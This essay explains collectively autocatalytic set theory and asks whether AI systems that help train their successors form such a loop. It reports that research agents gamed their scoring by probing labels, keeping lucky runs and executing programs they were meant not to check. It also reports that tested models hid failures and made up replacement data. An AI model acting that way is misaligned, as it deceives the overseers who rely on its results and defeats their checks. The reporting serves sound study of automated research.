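# Are AI self-training loops collectively autocatalytic?

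## What is a collectively autocatalytic set?

AI models now help to produce the next AI models by writing training data, scoring outputs and running experiments, which raises the question of whether this self-training loop is a collectively autocatalytic set. The term comes from research on the origin of life and means a network of chemical reactions that can make everything it needs from raw materials in its surroundings, where each reaction is catalysed by one of those raw materials or by a molecule from the network. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, proposed the idea in 1971, and mathematicians have since defined it precisely enough for a computer to check whether a network qualifies.

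The definition also applies outside chemistry. Huson, Xavier and Steel (2024) point out in *Self-generating autocatalytic networks* that a "reaction" can be any process that combines items and transforms them into new ones, and that researchers have applied the theory to ecology, economics and the evolution of culture. In an economic application, a factory acts as a catalyst because it turns raw materials into goods without being used up.

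### From one reaction to a collection

A catalyst speeds up a reaction and is still there when the reaction is over. In the simplest kind of autocatalysis, the catalyst is also a product of the reaction that it speeds up:

food + x → 2x + waste

In an autocatalytic reaction, one x goes in and two come out, with the extra material coming from the food. Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis*, trace autocatalysis to the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald in 1890. They note that the same form describes an infected person who infects a healthy one, and a bacterium that feeds on glucose and divides.

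In all these cases something copies itself. Kauffman's proposal dropped that requirement. He set it out in an appendix to a 1971 paper whose main subject was a model of gene regulation, and he argued there that replication is a property of a system of molecules and not of any single molecule. One set of molecules catalyses the formation of a second, nearly identical set. "No molecule need catalyze its own formation", he wrote, in a passage quoted by Hordijk, in *A History of Autocatalytic Sets*. (Wim Hordijk, with the mathematician Mike Steel, built much of the formal theory described below.)

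A collectively autocatalytic set can have as few as two members. Sievers and von Kiedrowski made such a pair in 1994 from two three-letter fragments of nucleic acid, CCG (A) and CGG (B), which bind to each other when they run in opposite directions. A strand made of two A's holds two B's side by side until they join, and a strand made of two B's does the same for two A's. Each strand therefore makes the other but not itself, and both multiply while the fragments last. This work won von Kiedrowski the bottle of champagne that Kauffman had promised for the first experimental example.

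Readers often confuse such a set with a hypercycle, which the chemist Manfred Eigen also introduced in 1971. In a hypercycle, every member copies itself and helps the next member copy itself. That is a much stronger requirement, and when Hordijk wrote his history in 2019, he knew of no chemical hypercycle made in a laboratory.

Kauffman returned to the idea in *Autocatalytic sets of proteins* (1986), where he also argued that such sets become almost inevitable once a mixture of proteins is complex enough. He called the property he sought catalytic "closure". The set must contain a catalyst for at least one of the possible last steps in each member's formation, and chains of catalysed reactions must lead to every member from a "food set" that the environment keeps replenishing.

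### The formal definition

The modern version of Kauffman's idea is the reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated set, or RAF set. Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, begins with a reaction system {X, R, C, F}:

- X is the set of molecule types.
- R is the set of reactions. Each reaction r is a pair (A, B), where A holds the reactants and B the products.
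- C is the set of catalysis assignments. Each is a pair (x, r), meaning that molecule type x can catalyse reaction r.
- F, a subset of X, is the food set: the molecule types that the environment makes available.

Now take some of the reactions, a subset R′ of R. The closure of the food set relative to R′, written cl_R′(F), is the food set plus everything that repeated use of the reactions in R′ can build from it. Formally it is the smallest set W that contains F and satisfies, for every reaction (A, B) in R′,

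A ⊆ W ⟹ B ⊆ W.

We compute it by starting with the food, adding the products of every reaction whose reactants are all present, and repeating until nothing new appears. This calculation leaves out catalysts, which matters for much of what follows. A reaction counts as soon as its reactants are present, whether or not anything is available to catalyse it.

A non-empty subset R′ is a RAF set if every reaction r = (A, B) in it satisfies both of these conditions:

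- Reflexively autocatalytic: there is an x ∈ cl_R′(F) with (x, r) ∈ C. In words, at least one catalyst of the reaction is either food or something that the reactions in R′ can build from food.
- Food-generated: A ⊆ cl_R′(F). In words, the same holds for all the reactants of the reaction.

A reaction can have a catalyst but lack a reactant, or the reverse, so we need to check for both. Hordijk describes simulations, published in 2011, in which a group of researchers in Italy looked for closed loops of catalysis but ignored the food requirement. The sets they found were fragile and short-lived. After the group corrected the definition, its simulations produced sets that sustained themselves.

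The food set belongs to its own closure, so a food item can serve as a catalyst. Huson and colleagues regard this as a strength of the theory, because metal ions catalyse many reactions in living cells and come from outside. Some other theories are stricter. The "(M,R) systems" of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, for example, must produce all their own catalysts. By contrast, a network whose own products catalyse nothing can still be a RAF set if the food set supplies every catalyst and the reactants are obtainable. Knowing that a network is a RAF set is therefore not very informative without knowing what the food set contains.

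Some chemists object that the definition is also too strict in requiring every reaction to have a catalyst. They argue that many reactions must have run without one before there were enzymes, and that a theory of early metabolism should not exclude them. Huson and colleagues widen C to allow for this. In their version, a reaction has one or more catalyst *sets*, and all the members of at least one set must be available. A catalyst set can contain several molecules that only work together (one enzyme in amino acid metabolism needs both a metal and an organic helper molecule), or it can be empty, which means the reaction is fast enough on its own. In one large metabolic data set, 1,052 of 5,994 reactions involved combinations of two or more catalysts.

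### Running the RAF algorithm by hand

A network with n reactions has 2ⁿ subsets, so checking them all is feasible only for very small networks. The RAF algorithm instead starts with the full set of reactions, R′ = R, and removes reactions in passes. In each pass, it computes the closure of the food set under R′, then deletes from R′ every reaction that has no catalyst in that closure or has a reactant missing from it. It stops when a pass deletes nothing.

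Hordijk illustrates this with a network of four food types (f₁ to f₄), six products (p₁ to p₆) and six reactions:

| Reaction | Possible catalyst | Result |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | p₂ | remains |
| r₂ | p₁ | remains |
| r₃ | p₄ | remains |
| r₄ | p₄ | remains |
| r₅ | p₆ | deleted after r₆ |
| r₆ | none | deleted at once |

Reaction r₆ has no catalyst, so the algorithm deletes it. The only catalyst for r₅ is p₆, which r₆ produces. The closure ignores catalysis, so it may have included p₆ before the algorithm deleted r₆. Without r₆, p₆ is no longer in the closure, so the algorithm deletes r₅ too. The closure of the remaining reactions still contains all the reactants of r₁ to r₄ and a catalyst for each, so the algorithm deletes no more reactions, and {r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄} is a RAF set.

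Deleting reactions in this greedy way cannot destroy a RAF set. Deletion never enlarges the closure, so a reaction that lacks a catalyst or a reactant at one step would also lack it in any subset of the remaining reactions. The algorithm therefore removes only reactions that could not belong to any RAF set. If any reactions remain at the end, they form the maxRAF, which contains every RAF set in the network. If none remain, the network contains no RAF set. The worst-case running time grows as |X||R|³, which is manageable, and the average on simple models of polymer chemistry is better than quadratic.

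A maxRAF can contain smaller RAF sets. The example has two, {r₁, r₂, r₄} and {r₁, r₂}. The pair {r₁, r₂} is an irreducible RAF, meaning that removing either reaction leaves no RAF set, because p₁ and p₂ catalyse each other's formation, as the two strands did in the 1994 experiment. Huson and colleagues confirm that this pair is the only irreducible RAF in the network, so the other reactions depend on it. Deleting r₃ removes only r₃ from the maxRAF. Deleting r₄ also removes r₃, and deleting r₁ or r₂ removes all four reactions. Running the algorithm again after removing a reaction or a food item therefore shows how much of the network depended on that item.

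### Why some sets need an uncatalysed start

In this example, reactions r₁ and r₂ produce p₁ and p₂ respectively, and each needs the other's product as its catalyst. In a vessel that holds only food, neither reaction has a catalyst. The pair still passes the test because the closure calculation lets reactions run without a catalyst.

This rule is reasonable for chemistry, because a reaction still occurs without its catalyst, only slowly. Sooner or later r₁ happens unaided and yields some p₁. That p₁ catalyses r₂, which yields p₂, and from then on both reactions have their catalysts. Hordijk notes that the RAF set is present in the network diagram from the beginning but may take time to appear in the vessel. Chemists sometimes write a catalyst on both sides of the arrow, as if it were both a reactant and a product. Huson and colleagues warn against doing so here, because each reaction would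 then need the other's product before it could start, and the analysis would no longer find the RAF set.

Mossel and Steel defined a stricter kind of set in 2005 that needs no such lucky event. A constructively autocatalytic and food-generated set, or CAF set, is a RAF set whose reactions can run in an order where each reaction's reactants and at least one of its catalysts are already present, as food or as products of earlier reactions. The first reaction's reactants and at least one of its catalysts must therefore be in the food set. The example above is a RAF set but not a CAF set.

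CAF sets are much rarer than RAF sets. According to Huson and colleagues, studies of polymer models show that a CAF set requires an exponentially higher level of catalysis than a RAF set, and in the real biochemical networks examined so far, the maxRAF is generally not a CAF set. Golnik and colleagues give a reason to expect CAF sets to be rare in protein chemistry. In a CAF set, the small molecules that appear early must catalyse the formation of the larger ones that appear later, whereas in Kauffman's original picture the catalysts were nearly complete proteins.

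So a RAF set that is not a CAF set can start only if a reaction occurs at least once without its catalyst, or if someone adds the first catalyst.

### Net production

The RAF definition concerns kinds of molecules and ignores amounts. A separate line of work in chemistry starts from amounts, representing a reaction network as a stoichiometric matrix S with a row for each molecule type and a column for each reaction. Each cell contains the quantity of that molecule the reaction makes minus the quantity it consumes, so a catalyst that the reaction leaves unchanged has an entry of zero.

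Under the definition Golnik and colleagues use, a network is stoichiometrically autocatalytic if some of its molecules and reactions can be chosen to meet two conditions. First, every chosen reaction has at least one reactant and at least one product among the chosen molecules, with catalysts counting as both. Second, the chosen reactions can all run at positive rates that produce a net gain of every chosen molecule. In symbols, there is a vector of rates v > 0 for which S′v > 0, where S′ is the part of the matrix with the rows and columns for the chosen molecules and reactions.

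This definition and the RAF definition can disagree in either direction. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* (Kauffman and Roli, 2025) describes a cycle of three uncatalyzed reactions. One molecule of A combines with something supplied from outside to give two of C. In the same way, each C gives two of E, and each E gives two of A, so one trip around the cycle turns one A into eight. The cycle is autocatalytic by the definition based on amounts, but the standard RAF algorithm would delete all three reactions because none has a catalyst.

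Golnik and colleagues give an example of the opposite case. The food is x₁ and x₂. One reaction turns x₁ into x₃ with x₂ as its catalyst, and another turns x₂ into x₄ with x₃ as its catalyst. Both reactions have their reactants and a catalyst, so this is a RAF set. They can also run in that order from food alone, so it is a CAF set as well. It is not stoichiometrically autocatalytic because, although the amounts of x₃ and x₄ increase, the reaction that makes x₃ uses neither of them. The definition therefore admits a sequence of reactions that has no feedback and whose first step takes both its reactant and its catalyst from the food.

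In May 2026 Golnik and colleagues proved that this can happen only with CAF sets, because every RAF set that is not a CAF set contains a stoichiometrically autocatalytic subnetwork whose molecules include no food items. To prove this, they set aside the largest CAF set inside the RAF set and treated its products as additional food. Each remaining reaction must then have at least one reactant or catalyst that is not food, or it would have belonged to the CAF set. They then followed a trail from such a reaction to a non-food molecule it needs, from that molecule to a reaction that makes it, and so on. Because the network is finite, the trail eventually returns to an earlier point and closes a loop. This loop is the subnetwork, and every molecule on it increases in amount if the reactions earlier in the order of production run fast enough compared with the later ones.

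One of their examples is small enough to work through. The food is again x₁ and x₂, and there are three reactions:

- x₁ → x₃, with catalyst x₂
- x₃ → x₄, with catalyst x₅
- x₄ → x₅, with catalyst x₃

The reaction that makes x₃ is a CAF set by itself, so we can set it aside and count x₃ as food. Making x₄ requires x₅ as a catalyst, and making x₅ requires x₄ as a reactant, so these two reactions form a loop. If the reaction that makes x₄ runs twice for every run of the reaction that makes x₅, two molecules of x₄ are made and one is used up, leaving a net gain of one x₄ and one x₅.

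The theorem makes the RAF test stronger than its wording suggests, because a set that passes the test contains real feedback if it could not have started from food and food catalysts alone. The theorem doesn't settle whether a CAF set contains feedback, so each one has to be checked. Some contain a loop that grows, and others, like the production line above, do not. The theorem also shows only that suitable rates exist mathematically, not what the rates are in any actual vessel. In a 1986 paper that Hordijk quotes, Kauffman and two physicists cautioned that competition for resources can leave many members of a set so scarce that they are "effectively not present in the system at all".

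An irreducible RAF can contain many such loops, even though it has no reactions to spare. In *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis*, Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026) searched irreducible RAFs from random polymer networks for autocatalytic cores, the smallest subnetworks that meet the stoichiometric definition. They found up to 5,000 cores in a single irreducible RAF of about 50 reactions.

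### Evidence that such sets exist

Chemists have built several more since the 1994 pair. In 2004 Kim and Joyce made two RNA molecules, each more than 70 bases long, that catalyse each other's formation. The same year Ashkenasy and colleagues reported a set of nine peptides (short protein chains). They started from a 32-amino-acid peptide known to catalyse its own formation, designed 81 variants, calculated which should assist which, and tested nine in the laboratory. The results matched the predictions with a few minor exceptions. In 2012 Vaidya and colleagues made 16 variants of an RNA molecule that assembles itself from fragments, altered so that each variant could help to assemble others. Huson and colleagues report that a seven-reaction part of this system contains 67 smaller RAF sets, four of them irreducible, and no CAF set.

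These experiments show that collectively autocatalytic sets are chemically possible. They are weaker evidence that such sets arise on their own, since the experimenters chose the members and supplied large, ready-made fragments. In both the peptide set and the 2012 RNA set, each catalyst forms from the food in a single step. A 2018 version of the RNA system, in which catalysts take several steps to make, comes closer to what Kauffman had in mind. *Autocatalytic assembly of a chimeric aminoacyl-RNA synthetase ribozyme* puts the number of known autocatalytic reactions that bear on the evolution of biochemistry at "only a handful".

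For living cells, the evidence comes from running the RAF algorithm on databases of metabolism, as Sousa and colleagues did in 2015 for the bacterium *E. coli*. Enzymes catalyse nearly all metabolic reactions, but cells make enzymes from genes, and that process lies outside the metabolic network. The network therefore has no RAF set if enzymes are counted as the catalysts. The researchers instead counted cofactors, the metals and small organic molecules that many enzymes hold in place and that carry out much of the chemistry. Hordijk reports that, on this basis, just over 40 catalysts serve close to 1,800 reactions, and the network contains a large RAF set. The choice is defensible on chemical grounds, but it also shows how much the answer can depend on where researchers draw the boundary of the network and what they count as a catalyst.

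Kauffman and Roli summarise two later studies that extended the search. One found a set of 394 small molecules in an archaeon and a set of 292 in a bacterium, both from ancient lineages. The two sets share a core of 175 molecules and 172 reactions that is itself collectively autocatalytic. The other study found small-molecule sets in all 6,700 prokaryotes (organisms whose cells have no nucleus) that it covered. All of these results come from computation, and as Kauffman and Roli say, nobody has yet shown that any of the sets reproduces in a test tube. They also credit such sets with "constraint closure", a further kind of mutual dependence.

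## How do AI systems help to make their successors?

To run the RAF test on AI development, we need to know which processes produce a new model and what existing models contribute to each.

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with pretraining, in which they feed the model a vast body of text and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or part of a word. Post-training then turns this predictor into a useful assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, which are scored, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. All of this requires a lot of code. It also requires experiments, because nobody can work out on paper which data or training recipe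 will give the best model.

An existing model can therefore help by making training data, scoring it, writing the training code, or running and proposing experiments. In each of these roles, it matters who checks the work. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, use a scale of "loop closure" with three levels:

- Human in the loop: a person reviews each change.
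- Human on the loop: an automatic signal, such as a test, decides what counts as an improvement, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy.
- Closed loop: the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review.

Nearly all the papers belong to the middle level. The survey covers only what companies publish, so it may miss the most advanced practices.

Loop closure concerns human review, whereas the catalytic closure of a RAF set concerns whether every process has a catalyst. A loop that no person reviews could still depend on people for its data or chips.

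### Making and scoring training data

Researchers call training data synthetic if a model wrote it. A model's output contains mistakes, and a successor that trains on all of it will learn them. Over several generations, this can lead to model collapse, a loss of diversity and accuracy. A self-training method therefore needs a verifier, whatever decides which outputs are good enough to train on. Three well-known methods get their verifiers from very different sources.

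STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, dates from 2022. It needs a set of questions with known answers and a few worked examples of reasoning.

1. The model writes out its reasoning for each question and gives an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one and keeps the reasoning only if they match.
3. Where the model was wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there.
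4. Developers fine-tune the original model on the reasoning they kept, and the resulting model goes back to step 1.

Chen and colleagues describe this recipe as still central to self-training for reasoning. The model generates the reasoning but depends on people for the questions and answers. Checking only the final answer can also let bad reasoning into the training data when the model guesses correctly. Later methods reduce this problem by also scoring the intermediate steps.

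Many requests, such as help with a letter of condolence, have no single correct answer that a program could check against. Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) instead has the model grade its own answers. Developers first fine-tune the model on a small set of human-written examples, some of which show how to grade an answer. The model then writes new prompts, produces several answers to each, and grades every answer against a written list of criteria. Developers then train the model on pairs of the best and worst answers to a prompt, which makes answers like the better one more likely. The new model writes and grades the answers for the next round. If training improves its judgement as well as its answers, each round should provide better training data for the next.

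The writer and the grader have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite work that found this problem in self-rewarding systems that tie the reward to the model's confidence. These systems reward confident mistakes too much, so training reinforces the errors the model is most sure about. Using a separate model as the judge only partly helps. Language models that act as judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output.

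Absolute Zero (2025) needs neither human-written questions nor a model's opinion of the answers. One model sets and solves programming puzzles, and a code executor, which is software that runs a program and returns the output, checks them. Suppose the model proposes a program that doubles every number in a list and reverses the order, along with the input [1, 2, 3]. The executor runs the program and gets [6, 4, 2]. There are now three pieces, and the method can hide any one of them:

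- With the output hidden, the model has to predict what the program will return.
- With the input hidden, the model has to find one that gives [6, 4, 2]. The executor checks the guess by running the program on it.
- With the program hidden, the model has to write one that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

The model earns a reward for each correct solution and another for setting puzzles that it solves only some of the time, since it learns little from puzzles that it always or never solves. Both rewards adjust the same weights, so the puzzles can get harder as the solver gets better. The "zero" in the name means zero human-written training tasks. The model still starts from pretraining on human text, and people built the executor and chose the three kinds of puzzle.

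Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by how far a training loop can trust them:

| Verifier | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checkers, type systems | Covers few tasks |
| Execution feedback | Unit tests, compilers, benchmarks | A wrong program can pass |
| Learned judge | Reward models, language models as judges | Only as good as the judge |
| Intrinsic signal | The model's own confidence or consistency | Easiest to game |

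They find that self-improvement is strongest where the verifier is strongest, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. This pattern would explain why self-training has done so well in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check reliably.

In the newest family of methods, on-policy self-distillation, a single model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives extra information, such as a reference solution, that the student does not. Training then moves the student's word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's. The survey includes 56 papers on this approach, which did not exist as a separate line of research before 2026, and Chen and colleagues consider it the most closed training loop in routine use. However, a teacher given the solution writes shorter and more direct text, and the student may learn this style without the ability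 behind it.

AI-written material is sometimes a poor substitute for human-written material. SkillsBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests "skills", documents that tell an AI agent how to carry out a procedure. Human-written skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models gave no measurable gain. Agents read skills while they work and do not train on them, so the result is only indirect evidence about synthetic data. It does show that a model can do a task well but write poor instructions for it.

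A 2026 system called A-Evolve-Training combined several of these roles. Its developers report that it ran the whole post-training process for a model with 30 billion weights, over four rounds and several weeks, without human intervention. The system proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched training runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. Its model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the top human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

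Partway through, candidates stopped improving on the external target but kept setting new records on the system's internal measure of progress. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. Chen and colleagues regard this as the first sign from the field that a loop can detect the corruption of its own verifier. But the system could detect the problem only because it had an external target to compare against. A-Evolve-Training is about as close to a closed loop as any published system, yet people still chose its objective and the range of changes it could try.

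### Writing the code that trains models

Training code is well suited to automation because a computer can measure whether a new version is faster and still gives correct results. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a collection of candidate programs. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to them, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

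AlphaEvolve found faster routines for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres and simplified some circuits in Google's AI chips. According to Google, one of the new routines ran 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so Gemini models helped to speed up the training of Gemini. Chen and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the clearest existing case of AI output feeding back into AI development, though the direct gain in training time was small.

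By 2026, researchers had applied the same kind of search to training methods. A system called POISE, for example, looks for new reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, whereas AlphaEvolve sped up an existing calculation in Gemini's training.

Evolutionary search of this kind suits problems with a clear score. Much of the other code behind a model is ordinary software engineering, and the most detailed public figures on AI's share of that work are self-reported by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter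 of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this last figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Neither figure shows how much Claude contributes to new models, since the codebase also serves Anthropic's products. Both mostly describe work that an engineer still directs. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before anyone can merge them. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Claude therefore both writes and checks the code. People also review it, and Anthropic reports that this human review has become a bottleneck.

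Anthropic repeats a more direct test of training code with each new model. Claude receives the training code for a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must pass every correctness check that the original passed. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

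The comparison between models is informative because they all start from the same code. The figure of 52 is less informative because, as Anthropic points out, the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and it doesn't show how much real training would speed up. AlphaEvolve's 1% gain suggests that gains can be much smaller when engineers have already spent years on the code.

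Claude has also improved at tasks without a precise specification. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude decided which sessions counted as successes. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

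### Running and proposing experiments

Faster code lets researchers run more experiments, but someone still has to decide which ones to run. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this job to a team of AI agents at Anthropic.

The agents worked on a problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People will face a version of this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, the weak teacher was a model with half a billion weights, and the strong student had four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat responses people would prefer. Success meant closing the gap between the weak teacher's accuracy and the accuracy that the strong model reaches when it trains on the correct answers:

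performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then took over. They proposed hypotheses, wrote code, trained models, and shared their findings on a common forum. Within five days they reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000.

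The methods the agents found are ways to score and select training data. In one, the agents checked how well each of the weak teacher's labels fitted the strong model's internal representation of the example, and trained only on the half that fitted best. This method recovered 0.75 of the gap. So within a single project, AI systems ran the experiments, wrote the code and selected the training data.

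The 0.97 may overstate the agents' success. They could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, so the final figure is the best of many attempts on the same test. Some agents exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest, or by changing their prediction for a single example to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a programming version of the task, agents ran the programs to find out which were correct, although they were supposed to learn this from the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

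When tested on new problems, the agents' best method worked on both mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers then tried one of the other top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they did not get a strong enough signal from the larger model, and they had tried only one simple way of eliciting its preferences. Still, a method that works on a small model does not help build the next large one until someone makes it work at that scale.

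Despite the word "automated", people also chose the problem, built and later audited the automatic scoring system, and gave each agent a different general direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made slower progress. This level of human involvement counts as "human on the loop" on the scale of loop closure.

Anthropic extended this approach in August 2026 to ten kinds of alignment failure, in which a model behaves against its developers' intentions. For deception, Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour and human researchers closed 20%. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had experimented on, which is better evidence of transfer than the earlier project offered. The comparison with people is again uneven, because the 28 human safety researchers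 had at most eight hours each to devise a method and could not test and revise their submissions, whereas the agents could.

All these projects had a number that the agents could try to raise, but most research questions do not come with one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on two such questions, taken from unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each was the central question of its paper. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

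The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections. The reviewers, who were confident in their judgements, gave one paper an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, got weak negative results and presented these as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

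Before submitting their papers, the agents asked other AI systems to review them, over dozens of rounds. None of these reviews recommended acceptance, and human reviewers later made many of the same criticisms, so the AI reviewers worked reasonably well as verifiers. But the agents responded poorly to the reviews, adding caveats to their existing results when they needed a better experiment.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, given the low scores and the specific faults the reviewers found. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. These results show what agents could do in mid-2026, and Kirgis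 and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

Earlier systems appeared to do better. In 2025, a paper by Sakana's AI Scientist passed blind peer review at a conference workshop, and Intology's Zochi had one accepted at a major conference, with some human help preparing the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues argue that such successes are weak evidence, because a developer can generate many papers cheaply and report only the ones that get in, and because conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

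Even a well-designed experiment is of little use if the agent misreports it. Chen and colleagues' benchmark puts models in situations where the only honest response is to admit failure. Seven leading models did not admit it in 34.2% of cases. When the data for a task were missing, all seven made up replacement data, differing only in whether they disclosed it. In a self-training loop, results produced this way could influence which data or methods go into the next model.

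Anthropic accepts that Claude is still weak at choosing goals, but gives two reasons why this may not hold up progress for long. One is that most AI progress comes incrementally, from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is already good at this kind of work. The other is that Claude's judgement seems to be getting better. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

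Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher had chosen badly, so these percentages do not show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. On 127 other occasions, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, but it concerns choosing the next step in an investigation, which is a different skill from choosing what to investigate.

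Chen and colleagues divide that skill into two parts. The first, judging whether a proposed direction is sound, is a kind of verification that researchers can measure. On SoundnessBench, which contains 1,099 research proposals with scores from human reviewers, twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic. The second, coming up with directions and noticing when a question is no longer worth pursuing, is harder to test because a verifier can rank the answers to a question without showing that the question was a poor one.

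### How much of the research do AI systems do?

The studies above cover single projects, so they do not measure how much AI systems contribute to a company's research as a whole. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development as automation of that work. Experts disagree about whether the growing use of AI is a sign that full automation is coming or an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

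According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

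Even when AI "leads" the work, a person still sets the task and supervises it. Roughly two-thirds of the work was at AL3, where humans direct the AI closely. None of the measured areas had reached AL5, the level closest to the survey's closed loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at that level would find a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

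The index is a self-reported prototype that Anthropic built from internal records such as Slack messages, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, which may differ from its contribution to the results. The 26% figure overstates that contribution if Claude leads many routine tasks while people make a few decisions that determine how good the next model is, and understates it if Claude leads the tasks that had been delaying everyone.

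OpenAI has made a similar claim about its own research. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in early September 2026 OpenAI published an update on its efforts to automate research. OpenAI claimed that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. This puts the "intern" closer to AL4 than to AL5.

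In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the models and their safety testing, does not mention this contribution. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how large it was.

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing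 of those questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The most thorough outside assessment so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff over 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings, published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI caused most of this acceleration. However, human researchers still controlled the process, and much of the benefit came from using AI as a research assistant. Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for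 Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The new estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, so METR's earlier doubts about staff surveys also apply to it.

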